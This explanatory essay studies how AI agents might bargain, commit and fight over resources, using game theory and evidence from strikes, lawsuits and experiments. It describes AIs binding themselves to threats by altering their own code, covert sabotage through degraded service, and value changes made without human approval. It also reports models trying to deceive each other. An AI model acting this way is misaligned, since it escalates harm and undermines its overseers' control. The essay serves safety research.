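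According to Baliga and Sjöström's survey, in 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied bargainers who can choose their demands. Each side demands the most that an uncommitted rival would accept. Giving in to such a demand is no better than fighting, so a side loses nothing by being committed when its rival is too. If trying to commit carries a small penalty, both sides always try, and they fight with probability q², where q is the probability that an attempt succeeds. With q = 0.9, they fight 81% of the time. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes conflict as possibly unavoidable if the sides can try to commit only before they start negotiating and can't be certain of success.

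Both sides would gain from agreeing not to try to commit. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the sides can't make such an agreement, because trying to commit is part of how they bargain. In the 1750s, Britain and France sent expeditions into the Ohio River Valley and built forts there to claim the land. Neither government wanted a war, but local decisions brought their forces into conflict, and neither side could then back down.

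### Why a worse war can be more likely

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2017), an early version of their 2020 article, Baliga and Sjöström add private information about each side's cost of challenging the status quo, which for a country might include sanctions. With enough uncertainty about these costs, the model has only one equilibrium, so they can work out how the risk of war changes when war becomes more destructive.

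The more damage a war would do, the more each side will concede to avoid it, which makes a challenge more tempting. During the Berlin crisis, an American visitor asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether the city was worth a war to the Soviet Union. Khrushchev said it wasn't, but that the Americans were "the ones that have to cross a frontier".

Suppose A and B are equally strong and hold half the pool each. An attempt to commit works 80% of the time. Each agent would lose between 0 and 0.2 by making one, and only that agent knows the exact amount. By the survey's formula, the chance of war is about 2% if each agent would lose 0.05 in a war, 6% if each would lose 0.1, and 15% if each would lose 0.2.

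When binding commitments cause the conflict, agents that are harder to hurt fight less often. When the cause is A's uncertainty about B's strength, better defences can have the opposite effect, so hardening an agent may help or harm depending on the cause. Baliga and Sjöström also find that the first effect reverses when war is extremely destructive. Once an agent would hand over everything to avoid a war, its rival can't demand any more, so further damage only makes a challenge riskier.

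A side can also gain by delegating its decisions to someone who minds conflict less. A developer could do this simply by training a tougher negotiator.

### The race to commit first

If the agent that commits first wins, agents have a reason to commit quickly. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries about agents that choose only by expected consequences. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Such an agent can control a rival by committing before the rival does.

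Kokotajlo counts an agent as committing "first" if it hasn't yet learned of its rival's commitment. B might sign its letter before A does, but the letter doesn't influence A until A finds out about it. Both agents would benefit from learning more before binding themselves, but each can gain by committing while it still knows very little.

Binding commitments could lead even agents that want to be fair into war. Kokotajlo imagines two very capable AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

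Suppose A values a share x of the pool at x, while B values its own share at its square root because each additional unit of computing power matters less to it than the last. The Nash solution gives A about 0.667 of the pool, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 0.618. If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands exceed the pool by about 0.05. They may fight indefinitely over that 5%, each believing the other is a bully.

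Kokotajlo argues that a race to commit first could make AI agents bind themselves before they were capable enough to foresee the conflict this would cause. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he thinks people are also bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily for her parents, she couldn't commit to doing it, but an AI could bind itself to a threat by altering its own code.

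Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. Racing to commit first would be pointless against an agent known to ignore threats. But an agent has to decide which demands count as threats, and the two AIs in his example went to war because they decided this differently.

### When the agents don't share an equilibrium

Models from Crawford onwards assume that each side correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) drops this assumption. Two agents, Alice and Bob, first choose the programs that will bargain for them. Once each agent knows the other's program, the programs make demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. If not, each follows the policy it has announced for a breakdown, which may be to fight.

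Alice can commit to part of her program now, such as never accepting less than half, and choose the rest after she has thought more or learned more about Bob. She could also hand the remaining decisions to a successor, or bind herself to a particular way of making decisions.

Alice can also prevent herself from learning about Bob's commitments. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might commit to a high demand before she can, expecting her to adapt to it. He has less reason to do so if he knows she can't find out about it. Schelling noticed the same thing about bargaining by letter, where someone known to be unreachable can't be deterred by the other side's commitment. But Bob can block information too, and then both may unknowingly commit to incompatible demands.

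Agents that can read each other's code can still make this kind of mistake if they have to choose their programs at the same time. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree on a slot, both get nothing.

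Each assistant thinks the other may have submitted a program that gives way to a rival that never compromises. Submitting "always slot 1" gets the first assistant 3 if the other's program gives way, but nothing if the other has submitted "always slot 2". Submitting "always slot 2" gets it 1 either way. It therefore insists on slot 1 if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to give way. If the second assistant thinks the same about the first, each insists on its preferred slot and they don't meet.

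Each assistant made the best choice given what it believed, but their beliefs couldn't both be right. In an equilibrium without private information, they wouldn't have made this mistake. DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information, commitments that might not hold, and the choices of human developers. He considers these significant simplifications but a reasonable place to start.

### Why a fallback can backfire

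An obvious remedy is to agree in advance on what happens when commitments clash. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments. If the agents' first demands are incompatible, they try to resolve the clash in a second round of bargaining. If that fails, they move to a third round, and so on.

A fallback can make both agents worse off because it makes committing less risky. Suppose that A and B can bind themselves with certainty to demand 0.7, and that a second round would give each 0.25 after a clash instead of nothing. If B is bound, A now loses only 0.05 by also being bound, because it gets 0.25 instead of the 0.3 that B's demand would leave it. Each agent therefore commits 80% of the time instead of 40%, and they clash 64% of the time instead of 16%. Their average share falls from 0.42 to 0.34. In this example, a fallback helps only if it gives each agent more than 0.42 after a clash.

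An agent could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it found that its rival had made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni points out that the rival could exploit this by demanding a lot and waiting for the agent to withdraw, so each agent may prefer a demand it can't take back.

A good fallback therefore has to leave the agents' original demands unchanged. DiGiovanni proposes two tests for this. An agent passes the first if it would have demanded the same amount had its rival refused to use the fallback. It passes the second if it would have demanded the same amount had it known about the refusal beforehand. For example, an agent that demands 60% whether or not its rival takes part passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% knowing there would be no fallback. It isn't clear yet whether agents need to pass both.

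### Changing the outcome but not the incentives

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every agent at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained otherwise. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that can be checked afterwards by watching what the agents do. In one version, the agents first promise what they will actually do after each combination of announced moves, then announce moves instead of making them.

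*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a game of Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and itself 0, but it never would because swerving is always better for it.

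Now the players only announce "dare" or "swerve". If at least one announces "swerve", the second player actually concedes, and the first shares the 8 with it. A player that alone announces "dare" still gets 5, but the one that announces "swerve" now gets 3. If both announce "swerve", each gets 4. If both announce "dare", they use a lottery that makes them actually dare with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

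Every payoff is now half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged and they should dare as often as before. Five in twelve collisions are deliberately kept real, because a milder penalty would make daring more attractive.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this method fails in a two-player game if normal play could lead to two different efficient outcomes, even if the players can also destroy some of their own winnings. It therefore fails for A and B, because when either gets 0.7 and the other 0.3, nothing is wasted and neither can get more without the other getting less. If these results have to stay fixed and the incentives can't change, the result of a clash has to stay the same too. Payments between A and B don't help, because they never have more than 1 to share.

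An outsider could help by betting on the result. Suppose A and B promise never to fight, and each receives three quarters of its old payoff plus 0.175. A payoff of 0.7 stays the same, while 0.5 becomes 0.55, 0.3 becomes 0.4 and 0 becomes 0.175. If their announcements clash, the outsider takes the remaining 0.65 of the pool. Otherwise, the outsider adds 0.1 to the pool.

If A and B still clash 16% of the time, the outsider makes an average profit of 0.02, and each agent's average share rises from 0.42 to 0.49. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that a bet of this kind is possible in almost any game where the total payoff can vary. But A and B could cheat the outsider by secretly agreeing never to clash, so the outsider would have to be confident that they couldn't collude.

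### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues instead have each agent submit a program that can renegotiate. The programs first work out the outcome of their original strategies. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise, they follow the original strategies. The two assistants could use such programs to meet in slot 3 whenever they would have chosen different slots.

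If agents had to agree on the improvement beforehand, they might fight over that too. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to get the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. In a dispute over a pool, this is usually what the agent would get by conceding everything. Being willing to go this far doesn't encourage a rival to demand more, because the rival would do no better than if the agent had given in.

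The guarantee doesn't prevent all conflict. In the example with A and B, a clash leaves each with nothing, which is no worse than handing over the whole pool, so the guarantee changes nothing. But if the clash also destroyed 0.5 of what each agent already owned, the guarantee would prevent that loss.

The proof assumes that the agents choose their programs independently, can check how each other's programs would have responded to other programs, and don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that a rival might use a crude rule, such as bargaining harder against any agent that renegotiates at all. He also reports that one of the algorithms is flawed because it offers its fallback unconditionally, so a rival has little to lose by being more aggressive. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple repair, but he hasn't yet confirmed that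 it works.

### Giving a rival something harmless to threaten

An agent could also make threats less harmful by adopting a surrogate goal, an idea that Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. The agent starts to care about something that didn't matter to it before, so that rivals will threaten that instead. Clifton's example is an AI that treats a threat to simulate clouds like a threat to something its overseer values.

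Suppose B threatens to flood A's servers unless A gives it more of the pool, and B would lose 0.05 by carrying out the threat. If A is just as likely to give in when B threatens to simulate clouds, and B would lose only 0.04 by running the simulation, then B should threaten the simulation instead. If A refuses, B loses less and A's servers are safe.

The switch works only if B believes that A will respond to both threats in the same way. Timing may also matter. A still has a reason to avoid provoking threats if it makes its other bargaining commitments after adopting the goal, but it may demand too much if it makes them beforehand, knowing that any threat will be deflected. DiGiovanni also warns that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, even when nobody is available to give it.

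A surrogate goal protects an agent only against harm that a rival does for leverage. If B wants A's servers for itself, it has no reason to simulate clouds instead of seizing the servers.

Oesterheld has pointed out a more general gap in the case for safe Pareto improvements. Even if one is better for the agents than their original strategies, an agent that is free to change how it bargains might prefer a third strategy that benefits it more.

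### Giving way to another idea of fairness

Clifton also mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. Under it, an agent sometimes accepts terms it considers unfair, but not often enough for its rival to profit from proposing them.

Suppose A thinks an equal split is fair, while B thinks it deserves 0.6. If A always refused, they would always fight, and if A always accepted, B would have a reason to invent standards that favor it even more. So A accepts 80% of the time. B then gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on average, slightly less than the 0.5 it would get from an equal split. A gets 0.32 on average instead of nothing. If B demanded 0.9, A would have to accept less than 56% of the time.

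This rule doesn't require the agents to agree on what is fair, and B can't gain by pretending to have a different standard. But if B sincerely believes it deserves 0.6 and insists on it, the agents still fight a fifth of the time.

### Clashes without an end

The models of commitment don't distinguish indestructible agents from others, so any conclusion about the effect of indestructibility rests on informal reasoning. If two destructible rivals make incompatible commitments, their fight ends when one of them collapses, if not before. Indestructible rivals may fight forever unless something releases at least one of them from its commitment. Unforgiving agents have the same problem, but agents bound by commitments might keep fighting even though both want to stop.

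*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that wear off at random. Both sides start with incompatible demands and reach an agreement once one side's commitment lapses. Suppose each commitment has a 20% chance of lapsing in any period. The conflict then lasts just under three periods on average. If the chance is only 1%, the conflict lasts about 50 periods, and if the commitments never lapse, it never ends. Better commitment technology would therefore prolong the conflict by making lapses rarer.

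The prospect of an endless fight should make agents more careful. Suppose that when agents that can be destroyed clash, one of them takes what is left of the pool, so a clash is worth 0.25 to each on average. They then clash 64% of the time, just as they would with the fallback worth 0.25. Indestructible agents that expect nothing from a clash do so only 16% of the time.

Binding commitments can cause conflict when agents misjudge how likely the other is to commit. If each thinks the other has only a 20% chance of committing, both will commit and clash. The resulting losses would continue until one agent collapsed, or could continue indefinitely if the agents were indestructible.

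Agents could limit the damage by giving their commitments an expiry date. Suppose A and B dispute an income of 1 per period, get nothing while they fight and have a discount factor of 0.9. If their commitments clash, they fight until both commitments expire and then split the income equally. The average shares in the table include the periods of fighting.

| Commitments expire after | How often each agent commits | Chance of a clash | Average share for each |
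|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 98% | 95% | 0.30 |
| 10 periods | 61% | 38% | 0.38 |
| 20 periods | 46% | 21% | 0.41 |
| Never | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |

When commitments have a short expiry period, the agents clash so often that both are worse off. An expiry period of 20 leaves them only slightly worse off on average and guarantees that every fight ends. But each agent would like its own commitment to last slightly longer than its rival's, so that the rival gives in first. An operator or a prior treaty would therefore have to set the same expiry date for both.

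With a variation on Yudkowsky's idea, one agent could provide a way out of the conflict on its own. A could bind itself to accept an unfair demand after fighting long enough that B would have done better to split the income equally, instead of accepting at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, this takes two periods if B demands 0.6, four if it demands 0.7 and seven if it demands everything. If B knows about the rule in advance, it gains nothing by racing to commit first. If B has already bound itself to demand 0.7 when it finds out, they fight for four periods and then A gives in.

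## What do strikes, lawsuits and experiments show?

Nobody has yet seen two indestructible AI agents in a dispute, so the nearest evidence comes from people who can hurt each other but rarely destroy each other. When a union strikes, for example, its members lose wages and the firm loses production, but the two sides usually go on working together afterwards and have to bargain again when the contract runs out.

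### How often unions strike

Unions strike in 10 to 20% of contract negotiations, according to a 1989 review by the economists John Kennan and Robert Wilson, cited in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000). American strikes last about 40 days on average. So in at least four negotiations out of five, the two sides reach a deal without a strike, even though they could do each other a lot of damage.

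The strike rate leaves out milder conflict, though. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, point out that American workers often keep working at the old wage after their contract expires, while talks continue. Economists call this a holdout. Workers can still pressure their employer during a holdout by slowing down, following every rule to the letter or calling in sick on the same day.

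In Cramton and Tracy's model, the union chooses the threat that benefits it more, striking if the old wage is low and holding out if it is high. In line with this, strikes are more likely after inflation has reduced the value of wages, or when unemployment is low and strikers can easily find other work. AI agents might make a similar choice. An agent that benefits from an existing arrangement could keep it going while giving its rival slow or unreliable service, and anyone who counted only open attacks would miss this.

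### How well private information explains strikes

The usual explanation for strikes is that the union doesn't know how much the firm can afford. A firm that makes a large profit from its workers loses a lot each day they are away, so it agrees to a high wage early. A less profitable firm endures a strike to prove that it can't pay more. A documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors and its Canadian workers shows union leaders reasoning similarly. One of them says a month on strike might convince him the company had nothing more to offer, but five days wouldn't.

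If private information causes strikes, there should be more of them when the union is less certain about the firm's prospects. The economist Joseph Tracy tested this by using swings in a firm's share price as a measure of uncertainty. He found that firms with more volatile share prices had more strikes and longer ones. This is some of the best evidence for the private information explanation, because uncertainty plays no part in models like Fernandez and Glazer's, where strikes happen even though both sides know everything.

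Wages should also be lower after a long strike, since only the less profitable firms hold out. The evidence for this is mixed. One study of American contracts found that wages fell by 3% for every 100 days of strike, or just over 1% for a strike of average length. The economist David Card found no significant relationship between wages and the length of a strike.

The length of strikes is also hard to explain. If the union can change its demand every day, the simplest model predicts that the union will quickly lower it to what even a poor firm would accept. Forty days is probably too long to fit that prediction. One possible reason is that a firm may lose little until it has sold its stock of finished goods, so holding out for the first few weeks reveals little about what it can afford. Similarly, an AI agent with large reserves might be able to ignore an attack until they ran low, and its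 rival would learn little about its resolve before then.

In another version of the theory, the firm waits before making an offer to show how little it can pay. This version allows longer strikes, but it predicts disputes in more than half of all negotiations, which is far too many. Economists can fix this by assuming that starting a strike has a fixed cost, but Ausubel and colleagues note that the model can then produce any strike rate.

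They put less weight on the war of attrition model because wage disputes usually end in a compromise rather than one side getting everything. That's a reason to be careful about applying the model to AI agents fighting over something they could divide, such as computing power. The model may still suit disputes over a single indivisible system.

Private information explains some of the pattern of strikes, but only loosely. Researchers can't observe what the firm privately knew, even after the strike ends, and they have many models to choose from. Ausubel and colleagues acknowledge that this may give researchers too much freedom to pick assumptions that explain a particular fact.

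### Taking away the power to hurt

Hiring replacements for strikers can't destroy a union, but it can take away much of the union's power to hurt the firm. American firms did this more often after 1981, when President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers. In the 1980s, unions turned from strikes towards holdouts, most of all where the risk of replacement was greatest. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* estimates that a legal ban on replacement between 1982 and 1989 would have raised the share of negotiations with strikes by about 3 percentage points, a 30% increase.

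Canada provides a more direct test, because Quebec banned replacement workers in 1977, and British Columbia and Ontario followed in 1993. One study of manufacturing contracts up to 1985 found no significant effect. A larger study, covering 1967 to 1993, linked the bans to higher wages and to longer, more frequent strikes.

A ban on replacement workers is the closest thing in the field data to making one side harder to disarm, and it seems to have led to more strikes. The higher wages also fit Slantchev's argument that a side's ability to hurt its rival determines the best settlement it can hope for. However, a ban also removes a limit on what firms would pay to end a strike, since even a very profitable firm would pay only so much if it could hire replacements. This makes the union more uncertain about how much the firm would pay, which could cause strikes on its own.

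### When the same sides meet again

Unions and firms negotiate every few years, and each negotiation affects the next. Card found that strikes were more common if the previous negotiation had involved a short strike, and less common if it had involved a long strike or none. One of Kennan's models can explain some of these links. In it, a firm that gives in easily reveals that it can afford to pay, and the union remembers this in the next negotiation. The firm therefore has a reason to resist that it wouldn't have if they negotiated only once.

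Indestructible agents would have the same reason to fight, and it would be stronger because they may face each other hundreds of times. An agent might fight over a few servers that aren't worth a fight in themselves, to get better terms in all its later disputes.

But repeated disputes can also make fighting unnecessary. In a study of Canadian manufacturing from 1965 to 1988, the economists Peter Kuhn and Wulong Gu found signs that unions used holdouts to wait and see what other unions in their industry got. Holdouts that ended later were less likely to turn into strikes. If many pairs of AI agents had similar disputes, the first few might fight and the rest could learn from the results. This would work best for agents running similar models, because one agent's strength would be a good guide to another's.

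Even so, a union and a firm have more reason to make peace than two rival agents might. They need each other to produce anything, while rivals for a pool of computing power may each be happy to use all of it. The union and the firm also have courts to enforce their contract.

### Lawsuits and injury claims

Courts matter even more in lawsuits, most of which settle before trial. A trial is much like war in Fearon's model, with lawyers' fees in place of the losses from fighting, except that neither side can eliminate the other.

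The high settlement rate is encouraging, but lawsuits, unlike disputes between indestructible agents, have a judge whose decision is final, apart from appeals, and binding on the loser. Both sides therefore know what will happen if they don't settle, and they can be fairly sure that a settlement will hold. Two agents with no court above them would have to provide both assurances themselves, so we can't expect them to settle as often just because litigants do.

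Bargainers also have to choose among the many deals that would be better than a fight, and splitting the difference seems to help people do this. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examines seven kinds of real bargaining, including insurance claims for injuries, used cars, rickshaw rides and international trade tariffs. In all of them, people favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones. If an injured driver asks for $20,000 and the insurer offers $10,000, the next offer is likely to be close to $15,000.

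Keniston and colleagues show that rational bargainers with private information could behave this way in equilibrium. A shared habit like this might keep AI agents from fighting the kind of war Kokotajlo describes, in which each side insists on its own standard of fairness. But it could encourage extreme opening demands. If the driver expects to end up halfway, she has a reason to start at $30,000.

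### Haggling online

The largest dataset on bargaining comes from eBay, where buyers can make offers on some items and sellers can make counteroffers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* covers more than 25 million listings. A third of the negotiations end in immediate agreement, as they would between Rubinstein's fully informed bargainers. Most of the rest end in delayed agreement or no agreement.

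That sounds much worse than the record of unions and firms, but a negotiation on eBay may fail because the buyer values the item less than the seller does. In that case no deal would benefit both sides, whereas in Fearon's model of war such a deal always exists.

In an example from Ausubel and colleagues, a seller and a buyer each value an item at some amount between 0 and 1. Every amount is equally likely, and each knows only their own value. They should trade whenever the buyer values the item more, which happens half the time, but each has a reason to bluff. Even with the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer values the item at least 0.25 more than the seller does.

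They therefore reach a deal 28% of the time and miss one that would have benefited both sides 22% of the time. These missed deals account for less than a third of failed negotiations. They are also the least valuable deals, so the pair still gets 84% of the possible gains. If real bargaining is similar, most failed negotiations do no harm, because no deal would have benefited both sides.

The eBay data are also a poor guide to how AI agents would behave in a serious conflict, because buyers and sellers can't hurt each other by refusing an offer when both can find someone else to trade with.

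In May 2016, eBay Germany began letting people attach a written message to an offer, but only on desktop computers. To test whether talking helps, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared desktop users with people on phones in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*. They estimate that messages reduced the rate of failed negotiations by 14% among people who used them because they had become available. If half of these negotiations would otherwise have failed, 43% would fail with messages.

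People began writing messages right away, but the benefit took longer to appear. Backus and colleagues think this was because regular users were learning. In Slantchev's model, an extra message channel has no effect if both sides expect the same reaction to a message as to an offer. The German data suggest that real bargainers can benefit from such a channel, though only modestly. The messages may also have worked by conveying information that Slantchev's fully informed agents would already have.

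### Fighting for a lasting advantage

Human conflicts that no court can end can last much longer than strikes. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, note that civil wars since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average. By then, each side should know roughly how strong the other is and how much it is losing by fighting. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that many civil wars continue because each side hopes to win a lasting advantage.

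They tested this idea on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each game, two students competed for 100 points per round, and each lost 30 points per round to represent the cost of staying armed. Each student chose once whether to split the points or to "flip". If both chose to split, each got 50 points minus the 30, or 20, in every round.

If either student chose to flip, 30 of the 100 points were lost and the computer picked a winner at random. Both students paid the fee, and the winner got the remaining 70 points. From the next round on, the winner received all 100 points without paying a fee. The students knew how likely another round was.

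| Chance of another round | Average value of splitting | Average value of flipping | Students who flipped | Pairs that kept the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought much more when the game was likely to continue. They were far from perfectly rational, since about a quarter chose to fight when it could only lower their average earnings, and about a third chose to split when fighting would have been much better for both. But nearly all the pairs fought when the game was likely to continue, because either student could start a fight alone.

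The economist Pedro Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found the opposite. His players cooperated more when they were more likely to meet again, because anyone who cheated could expect the other player to retaliate. McBride and Skaperdas explain that retaliation is impossible in their game because the loser is gone.

Indestructible agents are more like Dal Bó's players, because the loser of a fight is still there and can retaliate. But they would still be tempted to fight in McBride and Skaperdas's game. If the loser came back after one round and the two then split the points as before, flipping would be worth 87.5 when the chance of another round is 0.75, compared with 80 for splitting.

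Flipping remains attractive because the fees are so high. In peacetime, the two students together spend 60 of every 100 points on staying armed, so even one round without the fees makes up for the fight. If the fee were only 10, flipping would be worthwhile only if the loser stayed out for at least three rounds. The students might not have followed these calculations closely, but the calculations suggest that defences that use up a lot of resources could be a problem for indestructible agents even if no victory lasts long.

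### Fighting before a rival gets stronger

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) also tests Powell's explanation of preventive war as a commitment problem, using laboratory games designed to separate this problem from private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. Private information may still cause conflict in other cases, because people who already have a strong reason to fight may not need another. Quek also examined Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 to check that the laboratory results had some connection to real decisions.

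*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a larger set of games, with 230 students at Nanjing Audit University in the three main versions. Each game had two stages. In each stage, the rising player proposed how to divide 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepted or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, ended the game and gave the winner all 20. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30% chance in the second.

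Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth an average of 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in that stage and had no reason to offer anything later. So a rational declining player who didn't mind the risk would always fight in the first stage. In the experiment, declining players did so 56.6% of the time.

In a second version, the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage was 70%. Fighting was then worth only 9, and the rising player could offer enough to prevent it. In theory, these games should always have been peaceful, but the declining players fought in 41% of them. In the third version, the chance was 80% again, but the rising player could make a single binding offer covering both stages. This should also have guaranteed peace, but the declining players fought 44.3% of the time.

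Both changes reduced fighting, but by much less than the theory predicts, partly because the rising players didn't make good use of their power to commit. In 42% of cases, they offered a total of less than 11 tokens, which wasn't enough. The declining players fought about 60% of the time after such offers and 32% of the time after better ones.

The experiment bears on the hope that AI agents could prevent wars by binding themselves to treaties. The folk theorem for commitments shows that a good deal is available, and here it was easy to find, since the rising player only had to offer 11. Many still offered less. Promises that the rising player could break had no effect on whether the declining player fought, so the students did at least understand which promises were credible.

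Some of the fighting had no material purpose. By the second stage, a fight was worth only 1 token to the declining player, and the rising player had never offered less than 3 in total. In the first version, declining players still fought in 11% of the games that reached this stage, almost always after being offered less than half. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these players cared about fairness and would give something up for it. Such fights weren't pointless to the players who started them, even though accepting the offer would have earned them more tokens.

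Victory in these games was also permanent, because a single fight decided who got everything from both stages. If a fight in the first stage had decided only the first 10 tokens, it would have been worth 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 to the declining player. A second-stage fight over the other 10 would have had a negative value for that player. The rising player could then have kept the peace with a first offer of just over 3. The case for preventive war in this experiment therefore depends on the victory lasting beyond the shift in power.

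### What made people fight less

Abbink and colleagues tried several other changes to the first version. The declining players started fewer preventive wars if the pair could exchange messages for two minutes before each game, or if they played every game with the same partner. In theory, messages shouldn't have helped, because nothing the rising player wrote was binding, but they seem to have helped, as they did on eBay.

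The cost of fighting had a larger effect. Preventive wars nearly disappeared when it rose from 5 tokens to 9, provided that the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. They became more common when it fell to 1. If AI agents respond in the same way, defences that reduce the damage from fighting could make a preventive war more tempting. To avoid this, the defences would also have to shorten the effects of a defeat.

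In an earlier experiment that Abbink and colleagues describe, one player could pay the other to keep the peace. Payments reduced conflict when they were binding, but not when the other player remained free to fight.

In the other experiment, players could settle a dispute by tossing a coin, but the loser could still refuse the result and fight. The coin toss could reduce conflict even so, although Powell had objected that a loser with a good chance of winning would fight anyway. People may feel bound by a fair procedure they agreed to, or they may expect the winner to fight harder after a refusal. An AI agent might not react in either way unless its training had encouraged it.

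### Would AI agents behave like people?

The students in these experiments played for small sums, taking home an average of $32 in Los Angeles and about $10 in Nanjing. Each sometimes lost a game and then played the next one, so none faced anything like the destruction of a state. They therefore resemble indestructible agents somewhat more than they resemble governments, although the loser was usually removed within a game.

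It's less clear that AI agents would share the students' habits. Fairness, caution and respect for a coin toss prevented fights in many games where a purely selfish player would have fought, but they also caused fights that such a player would have avoided. Language models learn from human writing and may have picked up these habits, but later training can strengthen or weaken them.

Evidence from language models is still limited. The Qwen model that gave up points to hurt an aggressive opponent behaved much like the students who fought over an unfair offer. Models that could read each other's programs have both cooperated and tried to deceive. Different instructions might have changed the behaviour in both cases. A model told to win no matter what may fight because of that instruction, and a model told to be helpful may concede more than it would when pursuing its own goal.

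A simulated crisis in which one side can wipe out the other also tests the wrong thing, since the chance of a final victory may lead the model to attack. A better test would give pairs of agents a game like Abbink and colleagues', but let the loser return after a few rounds. By varying how long the loser stays out, researchers could see whether agents stop fighting when victory is too brief to justify the fight. They would also need to repeat the test with different models and instructions, to check that the agents were responding to the length of the victory and not to the wording of the prompt.
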